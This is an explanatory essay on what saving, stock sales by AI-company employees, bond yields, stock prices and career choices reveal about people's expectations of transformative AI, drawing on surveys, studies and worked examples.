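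Some people who expect AI soon have stopped saving for retirement. In the Atlantic article *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, Wong (2025) reported that Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts no money into his retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave Wong a similar reason, saying he expected everything to be automated by the time he could use retirement savings, if people were still around.

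Soares's choice is evidence that he believes his warnings about extinction. It is weaker evidence about when AI will automate work, because he could expect a catastrophe before machines replace most workers. Hendrycks's reasoning includes both possibilities that lower Greta's saving.

People can save nothing without being certain of disaster. In the example, Greta still saves 9 when she is 90% sure that her savings won't matter. But if she could count on 30 in retirement from another source, such as a state pension or a house she could sell, she would stop saving as soon as she was 70% sure. Stopping is also easy to reverse, since a 30-year-old who expects to know much more about AI in five years can skip contributions until then and make up for them later if nothing has happened.

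Online forums for people worried about AI contain similar stories. According to one writer, an alignment researcher at a London party in 2022 said that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, despite government incentives, because they all doubted they would need it. Another forum member regretted every dollar in his Australian retirement fund. In early 2024 an OpenAI employee wrote that he expected to need his money within about three years, because he gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by then. He planned to donate much of it, partly to make the arrival of AI go better.

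Others in the same discussions still save. Two people replied to the story about the London party to say that they pay into their pensions. One person, who within a few months had come to expect advanced AI about 20 years sooner, kept saving for retirement but also spent more freely and threw more parties.

These anecdotes come from a self-selected group, since people who have made an unusual choice are more likely to write about it. Nobody knows how many forum members kept their pensions and didn't post about it. The anecdotes show that some people act on a belief that AI automation will come soon, but not how common this is, even among those who hold the belief.

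The post *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* proposes that people estimate the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time they retire, and save that percentage of what they would otherwise save. Someone in Greta's position who thought the chance was 50% would save 25 under this rule, compared with 33 in the calculation above. The post's rough calculations also suggested saving somewhat more than the rule says. The post makes an exception for people in Felix's position, who expect to lose their jobs soon.

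### Why believers may still use retirement accounts

Much of the argument on the forums is about where to keep savings rather than how much to save. A person who avoids a retirement account may be putting the same amount into an ordinary investment account, where she can withdraw it at any time. Anyone looking only at her pension records would wrongly conclude that she had stopped preparing for the future.

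People who expect AI soon can also have good reasons to use a retirement account. Suppose an American worker pays 24% income tax, and her employer adds 50 cents for each dollar she puts into her 401(k), a workplace retirement plan. If she takes $1,000 of her pay as wages, she keeps $760 after tax. If she puts it into the plan instead, the account holds $1,500. If she then withdraws the money early, she pays the 24% tax and a 10% penalty and keeps $990. She gains even if she withdraws it almost at once, and the same is true for any employer match above about 15%. Some plans, though, don't allow withdrawals until the worker leaves the company.

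Without an employer match, the answer depends on the type of account. In a Roth account, people pay income tax before they contribute, and they can usually withdraw their contributions without paying more. But if they withdraw the investment gains before age 59½, they generally owe income tax and the penalty. One forum member calculated that a top-rate taxpayer could lose 47% of those gains, compared with about 24% in an ordinary account. That is a strong reason to avoid a Roth account for someone who has made large profits on AI stocks and expects to need the money soon. It matters much less for someone with ordinary returns and a lower tax rate.

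People may also gain surprisingly little from changing their spending. Another forum member considered someone with $5 million to spend over 50 years, or $100,000 a year, who learns that there is a 50% chance the world will end in five years. If her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her spending and she earns no interest, her best plan is to spend about $182,000 a year for five years, then $91,000 a year if the world survives. Switching to this plan is worth only about as much to her as a 3% increase in spending under the old one. A modest tax penalty, or just the trouble of making a new plan, could be enough to stop her, and her savings would then not reveal what she believes.

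### What workers say and do about saving

Surveys of ordinary workers avoid the forums' selection problem. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) used questions added to a nationally representative survey of about 1,300 US household heads in December 2024 and December 2025. Among those with jobs, the percentage who agreed that they would save a lower share of their earnings in the next year rose from 11% to 21%.

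Workers who worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than other workers to expect to save less. This comparison adjusts for income, age, occupation and other characteristics, including whether the person had cut their saving the year before.

Chapleau and colleagues suggest that worried workers may simply have been short of money already, or expected to be soon, even though their answers look like Greta's response rather than Felix's. Someone who thinks she will be laid off in March may well want to save more but expect to save less, because she won't have a wage. Rising prices had a larger effect than worry about AI. In the 2025 survey, 35% of people who could afford less than the year before expected to save less, compared with 11% of those who could afford the same. Including this in the analysis made the estimated effect of AI worries slightly smaller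 and less precise.

In 2024, workers who feared losing their job to AI were roughly 15 percentage points more likely than other workers to expect to save less. By 2025 the gap had shrunk to about 5 points, because many more of the unworried workers expected to save less too. These estimates are based on few people. Only about 10% of respondents in 2025, or at most about 130 people, feared losing their job to AI.

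The 8-point result covers only workers who expected to save less, so worried workers could also have been more likely to plan to save *more*, with fewer planning no change. The survey also defined saving as money that a person neither spends nor invests, so a worker who responded to AI by moving money from her bank account into shares of chip companies would count as saving less, although she might be preparing for automation as Maresca's model predicts.

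*Threats of AI?*, a study of workers in Luxembourg by Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi, found an effect in the other direction. Workers who saw more risk from AI and other advanced technologies contributed more to voluntary pension plans. People in less stable jobs accounted for most of the effect. To check whether perceived risk caused the higher contributions, the researchers used instrumental variables, a method that assumes some outside factor affects how much risk people see but doesn't affect their saving in any other way. The result depends on that assumption, which is hard to test.

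The two findings don't necessarily conflict. A nervous worker could pay more into her pension than her colleagues do and still expect to save less next year than she did this year. Neither study is much evidence of when people expect automation, because people can worry about it without thinking it is likely or soon. A worker with a mortgage, for example, might worry a lot about a 10% chance of losing her job.

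### Share sales at OpenAI and Anthropic

Employees of AI companies make much larger financial choices, often with most of their wealth in their employer's shares. Before a company is listed on a stock exchange, they can usually sell only when it organizes a tender offer, in which investors or the company itself buy shares from staff at a set price. Walter (2026), in *OpenAI-Aktie*, describes three of these at OpenAI:

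| Date | Shares sold | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | $1.5 billion | $157 billion |
| October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion |
| August 2026 | about $7 billion | $852 billion |

In February 2026, Anthropic offered its staff a chance to sell shares. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*, outside investors had lined up $5 billion to $6 billion, and anyone who had worked at the company for at least a year could take part. Wilson (2026) reported in *AI liquidity* that employees of the two companies had cashed out $14 billion by June.

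These sales are weak evidence that insiders privately doubt what they say about AI, because most people with nearly all their money in one company should sell some of it, even if they are very optimistic. Suppose an employee has a risk aversion of 4, her company's stock has a volatility of 60%, and she expects it to beat a safe investment by 20 percentage points a year. By Merton's formula, which gave the best share of stocks for Carla, the employee should keep only 0.20 / (4 × 0.6²), or about 14%, of her wealth in the stock. To justify keeping 95%, she would have to expect it to beat the safe investment by 137 points a year. Her salary also depends on the company, which is a reason to hold even less.

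The amounts are hard to interpret without knowing how much each person owned. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* reports that more than 600 people sold shares in October 2025, and that about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. Those 75 account for about a third of the total amount sold. Selling $30 million out of $35 million is a very different choice from selling $30 million out of $1 billion, and because of the limit, the sales don't show how much either seller wanted to sell. Sellers also needed to have held their shares for at least two years, so for many this was the first chance to sell since ChatGPT came out.

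Some employees also have to sell shares to pay taxes. US employees generally owe income tax when they receive restricted shares, and exercising stock options can bring a large tax bill too.

Others want to give their money away. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reports, citing the company's prospectus, that Anthropic matched employees' donations of shares in August 2026 with about $2 billion of its own stock. Giving could reflect a belief about AI, since a donor who thinks the next few years are decisive would want to give now, as the OpenAI employee on the forum did. But many people give to charity when they become rich, and the company's matching made giving especially attractive.

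Some of the people who sold Anthropic shares were among those least likely to doubt AI. Protos reports that co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei sold shares in a tender offer in April 2026 at $25.91 each, less than a third of the price at which the company went public seven months later. It seems more likely that they wanted some money outside the company than that they expected the shares to lose value.

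Anthropic's staff got another chance to sell shares when the company listed on the stock market on November 19. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and up to another 35% after the company published its results for the 2026 financial year. The number who sold on the first day isn't known, according to 24 Chasa's *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията* (2026). Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу* (2026) reports that each of the seven founders planned to sell about 3.3 million shares for around $250 million. Those shares were less than 1% of what each founder owned.

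The timing of later sales will be weak evidence of what employees believe on the day they sell. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes a schedule that releases shares in batches, such as on the 27th and 48th days after the prospectus, so sales will probably bunch around those dates. After the first two opportunities, most staff will also have to use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* says that the law requires at least 30 days between making such a plan and selling, and that Anthropic will make many employees wait 60. A sale in June could therefore reflect what someone thought in April or earlier. The delay makes it harder for employees to profit from inside information, but it also means that a burst of selling under these plans can't be a reaction to that week's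 internal results.

The day after the listing, Anthropic's shares fell by as much as 10% before the market opened, which Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* linked to fears of heavy selling by insiders. Investors could have those fears without thinking that insiders knew something bad, because only 6% of the company's shares were trading freely and a large number of new shares could push the price down by itself.

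Even an employee who sells only because of her expectations may be making a judgment about Anthropic rather than AI. She could expect AI to automate most work by 2030 and still think that competitors will take the profits, or that the share price is already too high. Her beliefs about AI could also lead her either to keep her shares or to sell them. If she expects to lose her own job to AI, she has a reason to keep them as a kind of insurance, because they would probably be worth most in the future where she has no wage. If she expects AI to kill everyone, she has a reason to sell them and spend the money now.

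## Interest rates and bond prices

One worker's savings reveal little about when she expects AI, but savers and borrowers together set interest rates, which are public. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a January 2023 essay that long-term interest rates would be much higher if investors expected transformative AI soon.

The most useful rates for this purpose are the yields on government bonds. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it today and holds it until the government repays it. The payments are fixed, so a higher yield means a lower price. The US Treasury also sells bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices. Their yields directly measure the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation.

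### Why expecting riches or extinction raises rates

People like Greta save less when they think AI will make their savings unneeded or useless. If millions of people did this, there would be less money to lend, and some of them would also want to borrow against their future wealth. Governments and companies would then have to offer higher interest to find lenders for any loan that ran past the date when people expected the AI, even years before it arrived. This would happen whether savers expected rapid growth or extinction, so an observer doesn't need to know which.

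Economists summarize the argument in a formula called the Ramsey rule. With extinction as a separate term, it is

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *σ* × *g*

- *r* is the real interest rate.
- *ρ* is impatience, or how much less people value something for each year they have to wait.
- *δ* is the chance of extinction each year.
- *σ* is aversion to uneven consumption. If it is 1, someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much. If it is 2, she values it a quarter as much.
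- *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person.

Suppose impatience is 1%, aversion is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction. Someone who lends $100 for a year will be 2% richer when she gets it back, so each dollar will be worth about 2% less to her, and another 1% less because she had to wait. She therefore needs 3% interest. If she expects 30% growth, she needs 31%. With 2% growth and a 5% yearly chance of extinction, she needs 8%.

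Real rates never exceeded 5% in the data that Chow and colleagues collected. The size of the jump depends on aversion, which economists disagree about. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the academic version of the essay, gives a usual range equivalent to an aversion between 0.5 and 5, which implies a real rate between 16% and 151% at 30% growth.

### A 20% chance, 15 years away

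The 31% rate holds if everyone is certain that rapid growth is starting now. Suppose instead that savers see a 20% chance that growth will jump to 30% in 15 years and stay there, and an 80% chance that it will remain at 2%.

One could put average growth into the formula. Expected growth is 2% for the first 15 years and 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2% = 7.6% for the next 15, or 4.8% a year overall. That would give a 30-year yield of 5.8%. But this is too high, because the bond pays the same amount in both futures, and savers value the payment mainly for the future in which they are still relatively poor. With an aversion of 1, the price they would pay today for $1 in 30 years is

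*e*^(−0.3) × (0.8 × *e*^(−0.6) + 0.2 × *e*^(−4.8)) ≈ $0.33

The 0.3 comes from discounting for impatience at 1% a year for 30 years. The 0.6 comes from 30 years of growth at 2% a year, and the 4.8 from 15 years at 2% followed by 15 years at 30%. At a price of 33 cents, the bond yields 3.7% a year. If there were no chance of rapid growth, its price would be 41 cents and its yield 3%, so the 20% chance adds only 0.7 percentage points to the yield.

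| Chance of 30% growth from year 15 | 30-year yield from average growth | Correct 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 10.0% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 15.6% | 10.3% |
| 100% | 17.0% | 17.0% |

Making the AI future more extreme hardly changes the result. If there were a 20% chance that everyone would die in year 15, the yield would still be 3.7%, because a bond payment is worth almost as little to people who are already extremely rich as it would be if nobody were alive to receive it.

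The 30-year yield is also weak evidence about timing, since it would be 3.7% whether the jump might come in five years or 15. The ten-year yield is more useful. It would rise from 3% to 4.6% if the jump might come in five years, but would stay at 3% if the jump couldn't come before year 15.

### Growth expectations and real rates in the data

Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-linked bonds with later economic growth in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada. When real yields were higher, growth over the next 10 to 20 years tended to be faster. This is weaker evidence than the number of points on their charts suggests, because the data start in 1985 at the earliest and the periods overlap, so that the decades after 2001 and 2002, for example, share nine years.

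Their second test used professional forecasts of growth and inflation over ten years for 89 countries. When forecasters raised their growth forecasts by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, with a range of 0.2 to 1 point depending on the comparison. This supports the argument that real rates rise when people expect faster growth. But changes in expected growth never explained more than 10% of the variation in rate changes. For comparisons between consecutive surveys, the researchers left out any change in expected growth of more than half a point, so the data can't show how rates would respond to a jump of 28 points.

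They found no good data on interest rates and extinction, so they looked at how individuals respond to the risk of dying. When a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. According to the essay, people in Cold War surveys who thought nuclear war more likely saved less, but the academic version describes most of the same research as finding the opposite.

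At the end of 2022, the US 30-year real yield was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or financial markets were badly wrong. They also wrote that markets were "decisively rejecting" its arrival within ten years.

The claim about ten years is the stronger one, because yields would have been clearly higher if investors had been nearly certain of transformative AI within a decade. But a 20% chance of it in 15 years would have added only 0.7 percentage points to the 30-year yield, and nobody knows to within 0.7 points what that yield would have been without AI.

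### Real yields in late 2026

Real yields have risen a lot since the essay. On November 23, 2026, they were 2.58% on five-year US bonds, 2.78% on ten-year bonds and 3.19% on 30-year bonds, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026). Four days earlier, the Treasury sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at 2.903%, the highest yield at such an auction since July 2002 (*Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen*, 2026). The highest ten-year real yield on record is 4.41%, from January 2000.

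The 30-year yield is therefore about 1.6 percentage points higher than at the end of 2022. If the whole rise came from fear of extinction or hope of extreme abundance, it would imply a chance of about 1 − *e*^(−30 × 0.016), or 38%, of such a future within 30 years. The ten-year yield rose by about 1.2 points, which would imply an 11% chance within ten years. These figures would be too low if something else had pushed yields down at the same time, but they are more likely to be much too high, because several other things have pushed yields up.

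One explanation for higher interest rates is government debt. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, argues that investors no longer pay as much extra for the safety of US bonds as they used to. TIPSWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributes the rise in real yields mostly to the inflation shock from the war in Iran, along with more borrowing by the government and companies. In late November, investors also put the chance of a Federal Reserve rate increase in December at about 95%.

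Companies are also borrowing heavily to build data centers. Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge* cites an estimate that by early September 2026 the largest technology companies had issued nearly $280 billion of debt to pay for AI. Robertson (2026) reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that real borrowing costs had by then reached their highest level in more than a decade across major economies. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026) explain in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* that borrowing for data centers adds to the supply of long-term debt, which competes with government bonds for buyers. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) counters that many of these companies now pay noticeably more interest than the government, so their bonds are less of a substitute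 for Treasuries.

This borrowing reflects the companies' beliefs about their own profits from AI. A company might borrow to build a data center because it expects to earn 15% on it, without expecting the whole economy to grow any faster.

Strategists at the bank ING estimated that AI accounted for about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields. They attributed roughly 70% of AI's effect to hopes for productivity and growth, and 25% to AI companies' debt. Their estimate covers ordinary bonds, not inflation-linked ones, but if AI also explained a fifth of the rise in the 30-year real yield, the 38% chance would fall to about 9%. Even 9% is on the high side, because most of the investors ING describes are probably hoping for growth of 3% or 4%, not 30%.

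A market column, *Can Wall Street keep partying while bond markets burn?* (2026), interprets the rise in real yields as a sign that investors expect strong growth. It notes that expected inflation has not risen much. This rules out inflation fears as the main cause, but heavy borrowing would also raise real yields.

In March 2026, when the 30-year real yield was 2.75%, Halperin still thought rates were far from what they would be if markets shared the expectations about AI common in San Francisco. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he said that an expectation of growth above 10% would certainly show up in interest rates, but an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect. This claim is narrower and better supported than the one in the original essay.

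### Bond yields around model releases

The level of yields has many causes, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies how yields change when there is news about AI. The first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (July 2025), covered 15 dates on which five AI companies released major models, according to MIT Sloan. The July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released models.

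They measured the change in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it, and repeated this with 30 days on each side. To see whether the changes could be due to chance, they drew random dates from the same years 5,000 times and measured the changes around those dates.

Yields fell around the releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the fall lasted about six weeks. For ten-year bonds, a change as large as the one in the 15-day window would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the probability was 3.9% for the 15-day window and 13.2% for the 30-day window, so the evidence for the longer window is weak.

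Most of the fall came before the release, starting 10 to 15 trading days earlier. Andrews and Farboodi note that outside testers had early access to some of the models, so news could have leaked. That is plausible, but the early timing makes it harder to be sure that the models caused the fall.

They then used Metaculus forecasts to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The median forecast date for general AI moved earlier with 17 of the releases and later with 13. Yields fell significantly only around the releases where the forecast moved earlier. The Ramsey rule seems to predict the opposite.

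Andrews and Farboodi allow several explanations. In a simple model where everyone gains or loses alike, yields fall if people expect less growth or think extinction or extreme abundance is less likely. To explain the fall in yields, the average release would have to lower expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the perceived yearly chance of either extreme by 0.098 points, or both by smaller amounts. Over 30 releases, the first figure adds up to 1.47 points, which is most of a normal growth rate of 2%. It is hard to believe that investors responded to three years of rapid AI progress by expecting so much less growth.

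A change in the chance of an extreme outcome that would make money worthless can't fully explain the price changes either. It would change the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds due on the same day by the same proportion. Around the releases, long-term ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones, which suggests that investors also came to expect less inflation.

The other explanations allow growth expectations to rise while yields fall:

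- AI makes shareholders richer but leaves the people who buy safe bonds poorer, so they save more.
- The gains go to wealthy people, who save much of their income and put some of it into bonds.
- Faster growth would bring in more tax, which makes US government debt safer.

Lustig, Kung and Paron proposed the tax explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. If it were right, insurance against a US government default should have become cheaper around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in its price.

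A follow-up by Daniel Björkegren, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. This could fit the explanations based on inequality, because a free model spreads its benefits more widely, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations.

Investors sometimes react to AI news by expecting less growth. On October 15, 2026, the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points even though two inflation reports were higher than expected, which would normally push yields up. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) attributed the fall to worries about AI. This is weak evidence, because bond yields often move that much in a day.

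The study is good evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but it makes the level of interest rates harder to use as a forecast. If good news about AI can lower yields, low yields don't show that investors doubt AI will come soon.

### Whether markets could be wrong

Chow and colleagues treat market prices as a reasonable starting point because mispricing gives traders a chance to make money. If yields were clearly too low, traders would sell bonds until yields rose. The essay estimated that, if markets were wrong about AI, there was easily $1 trillion to be made in US government bonds.

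An individual trader would find it hard to collect much of that. Suppose Yusuf believes in the 20% chance of rapid growth and everyone else ignores it. He thinks a bond that sells for 41 cents is worth 33, so he borrows the bond, sells it, and hopes to buy it back for less. If other investors come to agree with him within a year, he makes about 20%. If they take ten years, he makes about 2% a year, minus the cost of borrowing the bond. If the yield falls from 3% to 2% in the meantime, the price rises to 55 cents and he loses 35%. He also can't wait until the AI arrives to collect his profit, because by then he would be either dead or so rich that the extra money wouldn't matter to him.

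The reply is that Yusuf only needs other investors to change their minds, which could happen long before transformative AI arrives. Betting against bonds has also been profitable. An inflation-linked bond that made a single payment after 30 years would have lost about 30% of its value, after inflation, between the end of 2022 and November 2026. But Yusuf would have made the same profit if government debt had caused the fall, so the profit doesn't show that he was right about AI.

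The Federal Reserve's interventions in the bond market may also distort prices. Lustig argues that they hide what investors think about government debt. If so, they could also hide what investors think about AI. Investors also mostly read the same public news as the forecasters who failed to foresee AI's recent results in mathematics, so they probably haven't done much better.

### Unequal gains, new goods and the fear of extinction

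The Ramsey rule uses average consumption, but the average could rise while most people become poorer. Suppose a worker thinks there is a 20% chance that, in 30 years, AI will have halved what she can spend. If that happened, an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to her. Because of this risk, she would accept a 30-year yield of 2.4% instead of 3%. If people like her set the price of safe bonds, the risk of automation would lower yields by 0.6 percentage points. A 20% chance of 30% growth for everyone would raise yields by slightly more than that.

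Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Maresca in which the safe interest rate could fall to almost zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. His earlier model, in which households save to gain a share of AI labor, gave much higher rates. So even in the same economist's models, rates can rise or fall depending on who gains and which assets they own.

Chow and colleagues had anticipated the objection, replying that wealthy people have the most influence on asset prices, so rates would rise if the wealthy expected to become much richer and saved less. This argument is weaker if the rich keep saving most of what they gain. Chow and colleagues also argued that 30% growth would be impossible without benefits for the whole economy. That depends on politics as much as on economics, since machines could produce a great deal for a few owners.

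Another objection is that growth doesn't make everything cheaper. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) says that economic growth "is not really one thing". AI might make legal advice and software almost free while land near a city center becomes more expensive. Someone who wants a house there might save more because she expects AI. New goods could have a similar effect. If AI invents a treatment that adds ten healthy years to people's lives, an extra dollar may be worth as much to someone then, when she is richer, as it is now. Chow and colleagues accept that rates might not rise in such a world, although a risk of extinction would still raise them. They also accept that rapid growth wouldn't raise rates if people cared only about being richer than their neighbors.

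It is also uncertain whether people who fear extinction spend more. A person can save as if she were certain to survive. This isn't the best plan for someone like Greta, but she may gain little by changing it. Many parents would also save for their children as long as there was any chance the children would need the money.

If AI might cause a disaster that most people would survive, they have a reason to save more, which lowers interest rates. The risk of extinction has the opposite effect. Investors who worry about AI probably have both in mind, so the two effects partly cancel out.

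### What stock prices can add

Chow and colleagues consider stock prices harder to interpret than interest rates as evidence of expectations about AI. Hopes for AI raise share prices, but fear of extinction lowers them because extinction would make shares worthless. The company that builds transformative AI might not keep the profits, because it has promised to give them away or because a government takes it over. It might also not have public shares. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded in 2023.

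Even when investors expect only good outcomes, faster growth can lower stock prices. A standard formula for the price of a share is

*price* = *dividend* / (*required return* − *dividend growth*)

Suppose that shareholders require the real interest rate from the Ramsey rule plus 4 points for risk, that impatience is 1%, and that dividends grow as fast as the economy. If investors come to expect permanent growth of 5% instead of 2%, the price of a share that pays a dividend of $1 changes as follows:

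| Aversion to uneven consumption | Price at 2% growth | Price at 5% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $25 | $40 |
| 1 | $20 | $20 |
| 2 | $14 | $10 |

With an aversion of 1, the higher interest rate exactly offsets the faster growth in dividends. With an aversion of 2, it more than offsets the same growth, and the share price falls by almost a third.

Stock prices can also rise without faster growth. If AI let companies replace workers and keep the wages as profit, dividends could rise by 60% while the economy grew at 2%. In the first row of the table, that would lift the price from $25 to $40, as much as the faster growth would.

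Looking at stocks and bonds together helps somewhat to distinguish faster growth for everyone from a shift from wages to profits. Faster growth should raise real yields, while a shift to profits should leave them unchanged or lower them. By early October 2026, the S&P 500 index of large US companies had risen by about 15% since the start of the year, and real yields had risen too. This fits faster growth better than a shift to profits alone. But companies that expect to replace workers will also borrow to build data centers, which can raise real yields even if the economy doesn't grow faster.

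Andrews and Farboodi also checked the S&P 500 and the chipmaker Nvidia around model releases, and found little unusual movement in either. This counts against explanations in which yields fall because AI news makes shareholders richer, since share prices should then have risen around the same dates. An asset whose payments rose and fell with wages would help distinguish faster growth from higher profits, but there is no large market for one.

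## Career choices, schooling and hiring

A degree or an apprenticeship is an investment in the future pay of a particular kind of work, unlike a bond or a share. It takes years and pays off only if employers still want that work long afterward. A student who starts training as an accountant in 2026 is in effect betting on demand for accountants in the 2030s and 2040s.

### How long a career has to last

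Suppose Tessa is choosing between programming, which pays $100,000 a year, and nursing, which pays $80,000. The two degrees take equally long, and she expects to work for 40 years afterward. If AI automates programming after *T* years and she then has to take a job that pays $50,000, programming earns her more when (in thousands of dollars, ignoring interest)

100*T* + 50 × (40 − *T*) > 80 × 40

This is true if *T* is more than 24. But Tessa may be able to change careers later, and she may like programming for its own sake.

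| Tessa's situation | How long programming must last to be the better choice |
|---|---|
| She can't retrain | 24 years |
| She can retrain as a nurse in two unpaid years | 8 years |
| She can retrain, and enjoying programming is worth $10,000 a year to her | a little over 5 years |

An observer who sees Tessa choose programming therefore learns only that she expects it to last more than some number of years, which could be 24, eight or five. The same difficulty arises in the economic model in *Field Choice, Skill Specificity, and Labor Market Disruptions*, because its students look ahead when they pick a field and some fields make it easier than others to change occupation later. A degree that is useful for only one job is better evidence of what a student expects than a degree that leads to many.

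Some students can't act on their beliefs. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *College students are voting with their feet on AI* that nursing programs have limited places, so someone who wants to leave programming for nursing may have to stay.

Tessa's choice of subject also depends only on which job she thinks is safer. If she expected AI to do both jobs by 2032, she would have no reason to prefer nursing. College enrollment is better evidence of whether people expect full automation soon, since four years of fees are a poor investment for someone who expects AI to do every job soon after she graduates. Total US enrollment was 0.2% higher in fall 2026 than a year earlier (National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends*, 2026). Americans' opinion of college has worsened, but their behavior has changed much less (Barshay, *Americans may have soured on college*,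 2026). This suggests that few families expect full automation within a few years, but the evidence is weak because people also go to college out of habit or because they can't find a good job.

### What workers fear and what has happened

For *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (2026), Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues surveyed about 25,100 US workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. They asked workers how likely they thought they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20% overall, 25% among workers who used AI in their jobs and 18% among those who didn't.

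The figure for all workers comes from the last wave because earlier waves either omitted the question or limited it to people who used AI at work. The average also describes a typical worker poorly. More than half of the people who didn't use AI at work gave a chance below 5%, so a minority with very high answers must account for most of the 18%.

A separate Federal Reserve survey in 2024 gives another reason to doubt that people meant 20% literally. Workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason in the next year at 13%, which is about 24% over two years. If AI accounted for 20 points of that, only about 4 would be left for all other causes. People probably give a frightening cause a higher probability when asked about it alone than when they have to divide the total among all causes.

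Hartley and colleagues then compared occupations more and less exposed to AI, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Where they predicted AI use to be ten percentage points higher, job postings fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations, and the share of workers who became unemployed each month rose by 0.14 percentage points. Both changes could easily be due to chance. They conclude that the workers' fears "are not borne out".

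That conclusion is too strong. Workers who answered in March 2026 were forecasting the period up to March 2028, while the postings data end in February 2025 and the unemployment data in November 2025. The margin of error is also wide for this purpose, since it allows an extra 0.37 points a month, which would add up to almost 9% of workers over two years. The results are still evidence against mass layoffs in exposed occupations before the end of 2025.

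A later survey also found few losses. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had YouGov survey 1,250 employed Americans in July and August 2026, and about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 (Fortune, *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now*, 2026). The true share could be higher, because the survey left out people who were still out of work, or lower, because people often can't tell why their employer let them go.

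Workers seem to base their fears on what they see AI do. Among those who used it at work, people with above-average fear were more likely than the rest to use it for programming and mathematics, and less likely to use it for writing (34% against 49%). Every ten extra hours of use a week went with a 3.2-point higher estimate of job loss, even among people in similar occupations. These workers may be good judges of whether AI can do their work, but they can't learn from using it when their employers will decide to replace them.

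### Experiments that try to change beliefs

Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, asked roughly 4,300 US workers how likely they were to lose their job to robots or AI within ten years. The average answer was 35%. Workers who gave higher estimates were more likely to say they would retrain or change occupation.

To find out whether the fear caused the plans, Golin and Rauh told a random half of participants what other workers in their occupation had estimated. Some participants learned that their peers were more worried than they were, and others that their peers were less worried. This had no significant effect on plans to retrain or switch. Similarly, in the study of college majors, expected pay looked important until researchers changed students' expectations. People who already want to leave their job may both fear for its future and plan to retrain.

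The workers who received bad news became more likely to say they would join a union, and they wanted higher taxes and more generous benefits. So their unchanged career plans don't show that they ignored the information. They may have thought that retraining wouldn't help.

Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, varied the predicted date instead of the risk. In March 2024 they told each of 2,440 US adults that experts expected job-threatening AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or gave no date. Shorter timelines generally didn't make people more concerned about job loss or more supportive of policies such as a universal basic income. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 date significantly raised worry by itself, perhaps because people found it more believable than 2026.

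The participants barely changed their own estimates of when automation would come, so the experiment can't show that people don't care about the date, or what they would do if they came to believe in an early one. It does suggest that one more expert forecast won't persuade them. Information can reduce people's worries, however. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) reduced them in the US and Germany by describing research findings on automation and jobs, although the effect depended on what people had believed before.

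All three experiments measured what people said immediately after reading something. In *Adapting to AI*, Chuan (2026) has registered a more useful experiment that will tell some undergraduates how AI has changed various occupations, then use official records to track their majors, courses and later jobs.

### Leaving computer science

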